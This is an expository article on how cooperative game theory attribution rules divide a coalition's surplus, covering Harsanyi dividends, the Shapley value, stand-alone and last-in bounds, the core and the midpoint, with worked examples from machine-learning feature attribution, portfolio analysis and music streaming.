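# How attribution rules divide a coalition's joint surplus: pessimistic and optimistic bounds and the midpoint

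## What a coalition's surplus is and what it means to divide it

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the result. If two players produce 3 units and 1 unit when working alone, and 8 units when working together, cooperation adds 4 units to the 4 they would produce separately. Neither player can claim sole credit for the extra 4 units, because they disappear if either player leaves.

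The players still have to divide the 8, and could end up with 5 and 3, 7 and 1, or even 3 and 5. An attribution rule is a general method for choosing a division, which assigns each player a number called a share. Economists use attribution rules to divide profits and costs. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the same rules for feature attribution, which assigns parts of a model's output, variance or accuracy to its input features. In both fields, the rules differ in how much of a joint product they let one member claim, from none to all, with half as the best-known compromise.

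### Games, worths and dividends

A game consists of a set of players N and a function v that gives every coalition S a number v(S), its worth. A coalition is any group of players, including a single player or all of them, and the empty coalition has worth 0. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes worth as the total, in money or power, that S has at its disposal at the outset. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes it as the least that S can secure without the other players. The two descriptions agree as long as outsiders cannot interfere with what S does. Both papers also assume that worth comes in a unit, such as money, that players can transfer to one another without loss, since otherwise there would be no single total to divide.

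The stand-alone value of player i is v({i}), its worth as a coalition of one. The total surplus is v(N) minus the sum of the stand-alone values. In the opening game, this is 8 − (3 + 1) = 4.

With two players, the total surplus has only one possible source. With three it mixes together what each pair creates and what only the full trio creates, and a player may belong to some of those groups and not to others. The economist John Harsanyi separated these parts in 1959 by giving each coalition a dividend, the surplus that exactly its members create together. The definition is recursive. Start from the worth of S and subtract the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it:

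d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), summed over every non-empty coalition T strictly inside S.

A single player's dividend is therefore its stand-alone value, and the dividend of a pair is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). For a trio, the recursion works out to the worth of the trio, minus the worths of its three pairs, plus the three stand-alone values. The plus sign is there because each player sits in two of the pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its stand-alone value once too often. The same alternation holds for coalitions of any size:

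d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every coalition T inside S, with S itself included,

where |S| is the number of players in S. Nothing gets lost in the conversion, since adding up the dividends of all coalitions inside S gives back v(S). The total surplus is then the sum of the dividends of all coalitions with two or more members.

The running example is a three-player game that *The consensus value* (Ju, Borm and Ruys, 2007) uses to illustrate the rule it proposes, also called the consensus value. Player 1 is worth 10 alone, and players 2 and 3 are worth nothing alone or as a pair. Player 1 is worth 18 with player 2 and 23 with player 3, and all three together are worth 30.

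| Coalition | Worth | Dividends of smaller coalitions inside it | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 10 | none | 10 |
| {2} | 0 | none | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | none | 0 |
| {1,2} | 18 | 10 + 0 | 8 |
| {1,3} | 23 | 10 + 0 | 13 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 30 | 10 + 0 + 0 + 8 + 13 + 0 = 31 | −1 |

The total surplus is 30 − 10 = 20, which matches the sum of the dividends, 8 + 13 + 0 − 1. The last dividend is negative because players 2 and 3 each slightly reduce what the other adds. Player 2 adds 8 when it joins player 1 alone, but only 7 when player 3 is already there. Likewise, player 3 adds 13 to player 1 alone, but only 12 to players 1 and 2. The negative dividend means only that the full coalition achieves less than the smaller groups would lead one to expect. In this game, two separate coalitions still always achieve at least as much merged as apart.

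### Four properties, and a rule that fails each

Most arguments about attribution rules rely on four properties, including efficiency, symmetry and additivity. A rule is efficient if its shares add up to v(N). It is symmetric if it gives equal shares to any two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. It is additive if, when two games are combined by adding their worths coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of its shares in the two original games.

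The fourth property, the null-player property, requires that a rule always give zero to a null player, meaning one that adds nothing to any coalition. As Dehez points out, a player is null exactly when every coalition it belongs to has a dividend of zero. Serrano calls this player a dummy, while Ju and colleagues use "dummy" for a player that adds its own stand-alone value, which need not be zero, to every coalition.

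Each rule below has exactly three of the four properties. The shares are for the opening game, with worths 3, 1 and 8.

| Rule | Shares | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each player gets its stand-alone value and nothing more | 3 and 1 | Efficient |
| The lowest-numbered member of each coalition takes the whole dividend | 7 and 1 | Symmetric |
| Players split v(N) in proportion to their stand-alone values | 6 and 2 | Additive |
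| Players split v(N) equally | 4 and 4 | Null player |

The proportional rule's failure is the least obvious of these. In a second game, each player is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 2, so the proportional shares are 1 and 1. Across the two games, the first player's shares add up to 7 and the second player's to 3. In the combined game, the players are worth 4 and 2 alone and 10 together, and the proportional rule gives them 6⅔ and 3⅓ instead.

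A division is called efficient if it hands out all of v(N). Serrano notes that such a division is efficient in the economist's sense only if forming the grand coalition was a good idea. When cooperation can do harm, the players might have had more to share by splitting into smaller groups.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that exactly one rule has all four properties. The rule now carries his name, and Harsanyi later showed that it has a short description in terms of dividends: divide every dividend equally among the members of its coalition. In symbols,

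Shapley value of player i = Σ d(S) / |S|, summed over every coalition S that contains i.

To prove that no other rule satisfies these axioms, take any coalition T and consider the simple game in which a coalition is worth d(T) if it includes all of T and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are null in this game, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split d(T) equally, and each gets d(T)/|T|. Every game is the sum of such simple games, one for each coalition, so by additivity a player's share is the sum of their shares in the simple games.

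In the running example, player 1 receives its own 10, half of the 8 it creates with player 2, half of the 13 it creates with player 3, and a third of the −1. Its share is 10 + 4 + 6½ − ⅓ = 20⅙. Player 2 gets 4 − ⅓ = 3⅔, and player 3 gets 6½ − ⅓ = 6⅙. The three shares add up to 30.

The Shapley value is better known by a description that doesn't use dividends. Players arrive one at a time, each receives credit for the amount its arrival adds to the total, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. With three players there are six orders. Player 2 adds 8 if it arrives second, after player 1, 7 in each of the two orders where it arrives last, and nothing in the other three. The average is 22/6, or 3⅔ again. The two descriptions agree because a coalition's dividend appears when the last of its members arrives, and each member is the last of them in equally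 many orders.

The theorem is only as convincing as the four properties it assumes. Serrano considers additivity the weakest of them as a principle of fairness and treats it mainly as a mathematical convenience. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without additivity or the null-player property, using only efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality requires that a player who makes the same contributions in two games receive the same share in both.

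Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, object more broadly. They argue that efficiency is the property that matters for explaining machine-learning models, since it guarantees that the shares account for the whole quantity under study. They see little reason to import the other properties from game theory, and they point to a much larger family of efficient rules. Each rule in this family divides every coalition's dividend among its members in fixed, nonnegative fractions that sum to one. Equal fractions give the Shapley value. Every rule in the family is efficient and additive and gives null players zero, so Shapley's theorem implies that any rule with unequal fractions violates symmetry.

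### A prediction as a game

When we apply this to a model, the players are the input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the worth of a coalition S as the prediction when only the features in S are observed. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so in practice we keep the features in S at their actual values, substitute values for the rest, and average the model's output over many substitutes.

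When no features are known, this procedure returns the model's average output, called the baseline, which is rarely zero. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the baseline in its formulas as the worth of the empty coalition. Subtracting the baseline from every coalition's worth at the start restores the usual convention that the empty coalition is worth zero, and leaves the dividends of non-empty coalitions unchanged. Either way, the quantity to divide is the prediction minus the baseline.

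In a prediction game, unlike a business partnership, a feature can lower the output as easily as raise it, which matters for the choice of rule. Hiraki and colleagues give an example with two features worth −3 and 2 alone and 1 together. The proportional rule assigns +3 to the feature that lowers the prediction and −2 to the one that raises it, reversing the signs. The pair's dividend is 1 − (−3 + 2) = 2, and adding half of it to each feature's value alone gives −2 and 3.

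How one fills in the absent features changes the game. The marginal method draws substitute values from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional method draws only values that are plausible given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional method as standard, but according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal method has become dominant, including in the most widely used software.

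A small model from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows how much can depend on the way unknown features are filled in. The output is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and the input is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. The prediction is 7 and the baseline is 0.5, which leaves 6.5 to divide. If only x₁ is known, the marginal method replaces x₂ with its overall average of 0, for an output of 3. The conditional method replaces x₂ with its average given x₁ = 3, which is 1.5 because a high x₁ tends to go with a high x₂, for an output of 3 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 9. Doing the same for x₂ and subtracting the baseline gives two quite different games.

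| Method | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | d({1,2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 and 2.25 |
| Conditional | 8.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 6.75 and −0.25 |

The joint surplus has opposite signs in the two rows, even though the model, the input and the rule are the same. Under the conditional method, each feature carries much of the other's information, so the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate worths.

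The effect also appears in real data. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, computed eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets that included real fraud cases. The versions differed only in how they represent absent features, and they fell into groups by how they ranked the features. Two that sample substitutes from the data without conditioning gave similar rankings, while one that sets absent features to zero ranked them differently from the versions that sample from the data.

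Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the choice of game is the most significant decision in feature attribution, and that no division rule can repair a badly chosen game. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first depends on the case. In the small model above, switching methods changes the second feature's Shapley value by 2.5. Keeping the marginal game and changing only how the features divide the dividend of 3.5 can move the second feature's share from 0.5, if it gets none of the dividend, to 4, if it gets all of it.

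## The two extremes: crediting a member with none of the surplus or all of it

In the marginal game from the small model, the second feature's share could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 4. Both figures come straight from the worths. The feature is worth 0.5 alone, and taking it out of the pair lowers the worth from 6.5 to 2.5, a loss of 4. This loss is the feature's last-in contribution, which for any player i is

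v(N) − v(N without i),

the amount that i adds when it arrives after everyone else. Since v(N) is the sum of all dividends, and v(N without i) is the sum of the dividends that don't involve i, the difference is the sum of all dividends in which i takes part. The stand-alone value v({i}) includes only one of those, the player's own.

If no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend, a player's share of the dividends is at least its stand-alone value (the pessimistic bound) and at most its last-in contribution (the optimistic bound). Either bound can also be used as an attribution rule.

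### What a member does alone

The pessimistic rule credits each player with its stand-alone value and nobody with the surplus. It is attractive mainly because it needs no theory of sharing, only a measurement of what each player achieves alone. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, describe this rule as one-at-a-time attribution. An analyst starts from a baseline investment process, switches on a single feature, such as a new return forecast, and simulates how the fund would have performed. Each feature takes one simulation, and none gets credit for a gain that also required another feature.

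The stand-alone value is harder to dispute as a floor. Dehez treats it as a minimal requirement on any division, because no player would join a project that paid less than the player could get alone. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) applies the same idea to subscription fees. Its axiom of reasonable lower bounds requires that an artist receive at least the fees of the users who played only that artist. The paper defines the worth of a group of artists as the fees of all users who played only artists in that group. The group's dividend is therefore the fees of the users who played every artist in the group and no others, which can't be negative.

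Suppose ten users pay 1 each. Four play only artist A, one plays only B, three play A and B, and two play A, B and C. The stand-alone values, which count only the fees of users who play no other artist, are 4, 1 and 0. The common pro-rata method, which pools all fees and pays artists in proportion to their streams, can pay an artist even less than its stand-alone value. If one user plays only a niche artist, 10 times, and another plays only a star, 90 times, the niche artist gets a tenth of the two fees, or 0.2, although its only listener paid 1.

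The stand-alone value leaves too much unassigned to serve as a complete rule. It accounts for only 5 of the 10 that the ten users paid. In the running example, it gives the three players 10, 0 and 0, leaving 20 of the 30 units unassigned. It does worst when members depend on each other most. Moehle and colleagues describe two features that bring no improvement separately but a substantial one together, and the pessimistic rule gives both zero.

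### What would be lost without it

The optimistic rule credits each player with its last-in contribution. Moehle and colleagues call this leave-one-out attribution, and it also takes one simulation per feature. It is the right number for some decisions, such as whether a fund should cancel one data source and keep the rest. The fund's managers need to know how much performance they would lose, not what the source could do alone. In the running example, player 3 is worth nothing alone, but the others would lose 12 if it left.

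The last-in contribution is also a natural ceiling. The other players can produce v(N without i) on their own, so they would do better to exclude player i if it took more than its last-in contribution. Game theorists sometimes call this figure the player's "utopia" value. *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (Gilles and van den Brink, 2025) credits the name to the work of Stef Tijs.

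When several players claim their ceilings at once, the claims can add up to more than the total. Dehez discusses legal cases in which several people harm a victim in sequence, and each act adds to the damage only if all the earlier acts took place. Suppose the acts of three people add damage of 50, 30 and 20. The victim would have avoided all 100 without the first person's act, 50 without the second's, and 20 without the third's. Each figure is a defensible measure of one person's responsibility, but a court that charged each person their figure would collect 170 for damage of 100.

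The overcount follows a simple pattern. A coalition's dividend enters the last-in contribution of every one of its members, so the rule counts a pair's dividend twice and a trio's three times. In general,

sum of last-in contributions = Σ |S| · d(S), summed over every non-empty coalition S.

For the running example this is 10 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 13 + 3 × (−1) = 49.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
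|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Last-in contribution | 30 | 7 | 12 | 49 |

The amount to divide, 30, lies between the two sums. Gilles and van den Brink call a game essential when this holds. For the same reason, adding last-in contributions does not reliably predict the effect of several departures. In the opening game, the two players' last-in contributions are 7 and 5, but if both leave, the loss is 8 rather than the sum of 12.

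Applying one rule to a game gives the same result as applying the other to the game's dual. In the dual, the worth of a coalition S is v(N) − v(N without S), the amount the full group loses if S leaves. A player's stand-alone value in the dual is therefore its last-in contribution in the original game, and vice versa. Choosing between the two rules means choosing whether to start with no members and add the player, or start with the full group and remove the player.

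### Every way of handing out the dividends

The dividend-splitting rules favoured by Il Idrissi and colleagues always produce divisions between the two extremes. For a given game, all the divisions these rules can produce make up the Harsanyi set. Dehez credits Valery Vasil'ev with showing that an efficient, additive rule with the null-player property is a dividend-splitting rule exactly when it never gives anyone a negative share in a game without negative dividends.

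The most lopsided divisions in the set come from selectors. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (Kroupa, 2019) defines a selector as a choice of one member from every coalition, who receives that coalition's whole dividend. The selectope is the set of all weighted averages of the resulting divisions. It equals the Harsanyi set, because splitting a dividend 70 to 30 is the same as averaging two selectors with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Peter Hammer, Uri Peled and Steen Sorensen introduced the selectope in 1977, independently of Vasil'ev, who was publishing in Russian at the time.

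With three players, there are two possible recipients for each of the three pairs' dividends and three for the trio's, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 selectors. Six of these correspond to orders of arrival, in which the last member of each coalition to arrive takes its dividend. No order produces the other 18. In the running example, one selector gives player 1 the dividends of both its pairs, 8 and 13, and gives player 2 the trio's −1. No order of arrival can do this, because player 1 would have to arrive after players 2 and 3, yet player 2 would have to arrive last. The resulting division is 31, −1 and 0, so player 1 gets more than the 30 that the whole group produces.

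When no dividend is negative, the most a player can get is its last-in contribution, and the least is its stand-alone value. A selector that picks the player at every opportunity gives it the first, and one that passes it over in every coalition of two or more gives it the second. The players can't all receive the larger, optimistic share at once, because each dividend goes to only one player.

### The core

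The core of a game is the set of efficient divisions that give every coalition at least its worth. The shares x₁, x₂ and so on must add up to v(N), and for every coalition S, the shares of its members must add up to at least v(S). Dehez describes such divisions as stable, because a coalition that received less than it can secure by itself could object.

The same two bounds limit player i's share in any core division. Player i gets at least v({i}), since {i} is itself a coalition. The other players must together get at least v(N without i), which leaves i at most its last-in contribution, v(N) − v(N without i).

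Vasil'ev, and independently Hammer, Peled and Sorensen, proved that the Harsanyi set and the core are equal when no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend. Every division in the Harsanyi set is then in the core, because the members of any coalition S receive all the dividends of coalitions inside S, which add up to v(S), plus a part of the dividends they create with outsiders, which can't be negative. Conversely, every core division belongs to the Harsanyi set, and this is true in any game. Jean Derks, Hans Haller and Hans Peters later found a simple proof of this in *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000). Hammer, Peled and Sorensen also showed that the two sets differ whenever a coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend.

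Music streaming illustrates the theorem. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero show that the core of their game consists of every division that splits each user's fee among the artists that user played, in any way. With the ten users above, artist A can receive anything from 4 to 9, B from 1 to 6, and C from 0 to 2. The user-centric method, which splits each user's fee in proportion to that user's own streams, always gives a division in the core.

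The running example has one negative dividend, so its core is smaller than its Harsanyi set. The division 31, −1 and 0 is outside the core because player 2 gets −1 but can secure 0 alone. The core is still non-empty. In a three-player game where merging never hurts, Dehez's conditions compare the sum of the three pair dividends with the total surplus. The trio's dividend is nonnegative only if that sum is no larger than the total surplus, but the core is non-empty as long as the sum is no larger than twice the total surplus. Here the pair dividends add up to 21, which is just above the total surplus of 20 but well below twice that, 40.

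Within this core, player 2's share runs from 0 to 7 and player 3's from 0 to 12, matching the simple bounds. Player 1's share runs from 11 to 30. Its minimum exceeds its stand-alone value of 10 because players 2 and 3 can claim at most 7 + 12 = 19 between them. Tijs used this reasoning to set a tighter lower bound. His method subtracts the other members' last-in contributions from the worth of each coalition that contains the player. The largest remainder is the player's "minimal right".

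The simple bounds are exact in convex games, where a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. Every game without negative dividends is convex. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) uses this result to report a range of credit for each feature of a model instead of a single number. One of its models, fitted to 807 mobile phones, predicts the logarithm of a phone's price from seven characteristics. The worth of a set of features is the variance of the predictions when those features vary and the others stay at a baseline. Because the model is linear, only single features and pairs can have nonzero dividends, and here none are negative. The penalty used in fitting drops screen size and RAM from the model, which leaves five features with nonzero credit.

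| Feature | Stand-alone value | Last-in contribution | Rescaled SHAP summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.300 | 0.633 | 0.425 |
| Storage | 0.160 | 0.439 | 0.259 |
| Battery | 0.059 | 0.267 | 0.172 |
| Primary camera | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.126 |
| Front camera | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

All figures are shares of the total variance. The stand-alone values add up to 0.565 and the last-in contributions to 1.435. The customer rating could receive from 30% to 63% of the variance without leaving any group of features with less than its worth, because it creates so much variance jointly with storage and battery capacity. The last column shows a common summary, the average size of each feature's Shapley value over many individual predictions, rescaled to add up to one. This summary gives both cameras more than their optimistic bounds. Rating, storage and battery generate about 0.905 of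 the variance by themselves, but the summary gives them only 0.856.

It is debatable how much this counts against the summary, which averages the sizes of effects on single predictions and was not designed to divide a variance. Features also can't leave a model as partners can leave a business, but the core's condition is a reasonable accounting rule even without that threat. If three features generate 90% of the variance on their own, an attribution that gives them 86% needs some explanation.

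### When members duplicate each other

The joint surplus can also be negative. Suppose two players, such as two copies of the same feature, are each worth 1 alone and still only 1 together. The pair's dividend is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Their stand-alone values add up to 2, twice the amount to divide. Their last-in contributions are both 0, because neither adds anything once the other is there.

A member now earns more by joining first than by joining last, so the stand-alone value becomes the optimistic bound and the last-in contribution the pessimistic one. Moehle and colleagues use this game to show that one-at-a-time attribution can assign too much credit and leave-one-out attribution too little. They also add the features in a fixed sequence, which distributes exactly 1 but gives all of it to whichever feature comes first.

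Crediting a member with none of the surplus is the more dangerous error in practice. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes two internal representations in a language model that play the same critical role, where the model needs only one of them. Researchers who delete one at a time will see no change in the output and could conclude that neither matters, even though deleting both would destroy the prediction. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

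The core of the redundant-pair game is empty because each player would have to get at least 1 out of a total of 1. The Harsanyi set contains every division from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because each player starts with its own 1 and the two then divide a loss of 1 between them.

Fitted models can contain a lot of this duplication. Delbianco and Tohmé also trained a model with 15 features to predict the size of retail orders, and computed the worth of all 32,768 coalitions. About a quarter of the dividends of coalitions with two or more members were negative. The stand-alone values, which are supposed to be pessimistic, added up to 2.39 times the total variance. The core was empty, and every division left some group of features short by at least 61% of the total. Some of the overlap is probably due to unit price, unit cost and margin being linearly dependent, so that any two of them give the model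 the same information as all three. The model had no skill on new data, so its attributions don't explain why customers order what they do, but they are still a fair test of the attribution rules.

Even the well-behaved phone model had a non-empty core in only 42% of cases when Delbianco and Tohmé refitted it on 50 random resamples of the data. In the others, RAM or screen size sometimes entered the model with a tiny coefficient of the wrong sign, which created small negative dividends. The median shortfall across all the resamples was small, at less than 0.1% of the variance.

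### Bounds for dividends of either sign

A player can belong to some coalitions with positive dividends and others with negative ones. Neither the stand-alone value nor the last-in contribution is then a reliable bound. To find the least that player i can get from any division of the dividends, start with its own value and give it all the losses and none of the gains. For the most it can get, do the opposite:

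pessimistic bound = v({i}) + Σ min(d(S), 0)

optimistic bound = v({i}) + Σ max(d(S), 0),

where both sums run over every coalition S of two or more players that contains i. Some selector attains each bound, so neither can be tightened without ruling out some way of dividing the dividends. If none of the player's joint dividends is negative, the bounds are the stand-alone value and the last-in contribution. If none is positive, they are the same two numbers in reverse order, as with the redundant pair, where each player's share lies between 0 and 1.

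In the running example, the trio's dividend of −1 widens every player's range by one unit at each end.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic bound | 9 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| Stand-alone value | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Midpoint | 20 | 3½ | 6 | 29½ |
| Last-in contribution | 30 | 7 | 12 | 49 |
| Optimistic bound | 31 | 8 | 13 | 52 |

These bounds are also the stand-alone values and last-in contributions of a different game. *On the Harsanyi payoff vectors and the Harsanyi imputations* (Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev, 2010) shows that the Harsanyi set of any game is the core of an associated convex game. In that game, each coalition's worth is its original worth minus all the losses its members might have to absorb from coalitions they form with outsiders. In the running example, the single players are then worth 9, −1 and −1. Players 1 and 2 together are worth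 17, players 1 and 3 are worth 22, players 2 and 3 are worth −1, and the trio is still worth 30. Player 1's last-in contribution in the new game is 30 − (−1) = 31, which is its optimistic bound in the original game.

The midpoint in the table is halfway between the stand-alone value and the last-in contribution, and also halfway between the two signed bounds. This is true in every game. For any number d, min(d, 0) + max(d, 0) = d, because one of the two terms is d and the other is 0. Adding the signed bounds therefore puts each joint dividend back together:

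pessimistic bound + optimistic bound = 2v({i}) + Σ d(S).

The last-in contribution is v({i}) + Σ d(S), summed over the same coalitions, so the right-hand side is the stand-alone value plus the last-in contribution. Halving both sides gives the midpoint.

Other reasonable bounds lack this property. Gilles and van den Brink study the smallest and largest amounts that a player adds to any coalition, a pair of bounds that also works in every game. In the running example, these are 10 and 30 for player 1, 0 and 8 for player 2, and 0 and 13 for player 3. The ranges are narrower than the signed ones because a player's contribution to a coalition is the sum of all the dividends the player completes there, including losses. The values halfway between these bounds are 20, 4 and 6½, which differ from the midpoint for players 2 and 3.

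With this identity, we can compute the midpoint from only the worth of each player alone, of the full group, and of the full group without each player in turn. Computing the signed bounds requires every dividend, and so in general the worth of every coalition. For the retail model, the midpoint requires 31 worths instead of 32,768.

The shortcut can hide gains and losses that cancel. Suppose player 1 is worth 2 alone, gains 4 by working with player 2, and loses 4 by overlapping with player 3, and there are no other joint dividends. Its stand-alone value, last-in contribution, and midpoint are all 2. Judging by those numbers alone, player 1 would seem not to interact with the others and its share would seem indisputable, but the signed bounds allow a share anywhere from −2 to 6.

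## The case for splitting a two-member surplus in half

Gains and losses can cancel like this only when a player takes part in at least two joint dividends. A two-player game has just one, so each player's last-in contribution exceeds its stand-alone value by exactly that dividend, and the two midpoints always add up to v(N). Ju and colleagues call the resulting division the standard solution for two-person games. Each player gets its stand-alone value plus half the surplus:

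share of player 1 = v({1}) + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2})],

and likewise for player 2. In the opening game, with worths 3, 1 and 8, the surplus is 4 and the shares are 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 2 = 3. The Shapley value is the same, since it divides every dividend equally.

Five arguments lead to this division, though some of them turn out to share an assumption.

### Symmetry

Subtracting the stand-alone values from the opening game leaves worths of 0, 0 and 4. Each player now achieves nothing alone, and swapping their names would leave the game unchanged. A rule that uses only the worths has no basis for favouring either player, so each gets 2. Adding back the stand-alone values gives 5 and 3.

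Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, proves that three properties are enough to force an equal split of the surplus. The rule must be efficient, and it must give equal shares to interchangeable players. If a player brings the same extra amount to every coalition it joins, including the coalition of one, its share must also rise by that amount and nobody else's may change. The proof needs neither additivity nor the null-player property.

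The shift condition rules out the main alternatives. Splitting v(N) equally gives 4 and 4 in the opening game. If we subtract the stand-alone values first, the same rule gives 2 and 2, which becomes 5 and 3 when we add the stand-alone values back. Splitting in proportion to stand-alone values gives 6 and 2, but after the subtraction both stand-alone values are zero, so the proportion is undefined.

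A defender of proportional shares would reject the shift condition. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) adopts proportional shares for two players, on the grounds that payoffs should reflect the relative scale of contributions. On this view, a player who makes 3 alone probably brings more to the partnership than one who makes 1, so the division of the surplus should depend on the stand-alone values.

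Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, raise a problem that remains even when both stand-alone values are zero. Two players make a profit of 1 together and nothing apart, but the project may require more effort from one of them, or one may represent many more people than the other. The worths don't reflect these differences, so Kalai and Samet study rules that give each player a weight and divide every dividend in proportion to the weights. With weights of 3 and 1, the players in the opening game get 3 + 3 = 6 and 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms behind these rules don't determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. Symmetry supports the half share only for someone who has no such information or has decided not to use it.

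### Order of arrival

If player 1 arrives first, it adds 3 and player 2 adds 5. If player 2 arrives first, it adds 1 and player 1 adds 7. Averaging over the two orders gives player 1 a share of 5 and player 2 a share of 3. Each share is the midpoint between the least and the most that player can add, which is a reason to use the midpoint.

The average is halfway only if both orders of arrival are equally likely. Kalai and Samet prove that every weighted Shapley value is also an average over orders, but with unequal chances. When all weights are positive, one fills the order from last place to first, choosing each player with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the players not yet placed. With weights of 3 and 1, player 1 arrives last with probability ¾, so its average contribution is ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6. Anyone who rejects equal weights can reject equal chances for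 the same reason, so the argument from orders of arrival adds little to the one from symmetry.

Sometimes the members also joined in a particular order. If a founder ran a business alone for ten years before a partner joined, the average gives half its weight to a history that never happened, in which the partner was there first.

### Joint creation

Ju and colleagues find the term "marginal contribution" misleading. When player 2 joins player 1, the total rises from 3 to 8, and the order-of-arrival method credits player 2 with the whole increase of 5. Player 2 could have produced 1 of that alone, but the other 4 needed both players. Ju and colleagues would split the 4 equally whoever came first, so each order on its own gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 3. The same reasoning applies when a player leaves, because both players produced the surplus that disappears.

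They acknowledge that the Shapley value smooths out the problem by averaging over orders, and with two players the results are identical. Their argument is still sturdier than the one from order, because it doesn't depend on how likely each order is. Suppose the newcomer gets a fraction α of the surplus, the player already there gets the rest, and player 1 arrives last with probability p. On average, player 1's fraction of the surplus is

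pα + (1 − p)(1 − α) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(α − ½).

This equals one half exactly when the orders are equally likely or the two sides split the surplus equally. If p and α are both ¾, neither condition holds, so player 1 gets ⅝ of the surplus and the shares are 5½ and 2½.

The fact that both players were necessary doesn't imply that they deserve equal shares. Casajus (2018), in *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values*, distinguishes equally productive players from mutually dependent players, who are productive only together. Two people who each make 2 alone, and 4 together, are equally productive, and every weighted rule gives them 2 each. Two people who make nothing alone and 4 together are mutually dependent, and weighted rules can divide their 4 in any ratio. One can call them equally productive too, but only in the sense that neither has any separate output to compare.

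The one-half share also depends on how we count the parties. Ju and colleagues concede that the outcome of their own rule for larger groups depends on who counts as a player. Suppose two programmers and a designer earn 12 together, and nothing if any of them is missing. If the programmers form a studio that counts as one party, the studio gets 6 and the designer gets 6. If all three count separately, each gets 4. The work is the same in both cases, and the argument that every party was needed applies equally to both.

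### Presence and absence

The dual game assigns each coalition the value that the full group loses when that coalition leaves, so in the opening game's dual the players are worth their last-in contributions of 7 and 5. The pair is still worth 8, so its dividend is 8 − 12 = −4. The players' interaction therefore looks like a gain from cooperation when we measure what each player's presence adds, but like an overlap when we measure what the group loses in each player's absence.

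| What we count | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Joint dividend | Shares with the dividend split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from presence | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Losses from absence | 7 | 5 | 8 | −4 | 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3 |

Oishi, Nakayama and colleagues (2016) define a dual for every rule as well as for every game. A rule's dual gives each game the shares that the original rule gives that game's dual. The half share is self-dual, meaning that it is its own dual.

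This argument can establish the half share without assuming symmetry. If player 1 gets a fraction a of the joint dividend, it receives 3 + 4a when we count gains and 7 − 4a when we count losses, and these are equal only if a = ½. Weights of 3 and 1, for example, give shares of 6 and 2 in the original game but 4 and 4 in the dual. Kalai and Samet reach the same conclusion for any number of players. They characterise the Shapley value without a symmetry axiom, using the fact that it is essentially the only rule shared by the family of weighted rules and the family of their duals.

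Sensitivity analysis, which traces the variance of a model's output to its inputs, uses the same two ways of counting. We can measure how much variance disappears, on average, when we learn an input, or how much remains when that input is the only one we don't know. Take the output x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ again, now with independent inputs and an output variance of 3. Learning x₁ removes 1 on average, and 2 remains when only x₁ is unknown. The joint dividend is 1 by the first measure and −1 by the second, but the half share is 1.5 by both. Mazo (2026), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, notes that the Shapley value is the same under both measures.

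Self-duality is a demanding condition, though, and a supporter of unequal shares can reasonably reject it. Suppose player 1 deserves three quarters of the gain. When we count losses, we can subtract one quarter of the overlap from player 1's amount, which gives 7 − 1 = 6, so the shares are 6 and 2 either way. The fractions have to be equal only if we must use the same ones in both calculations.

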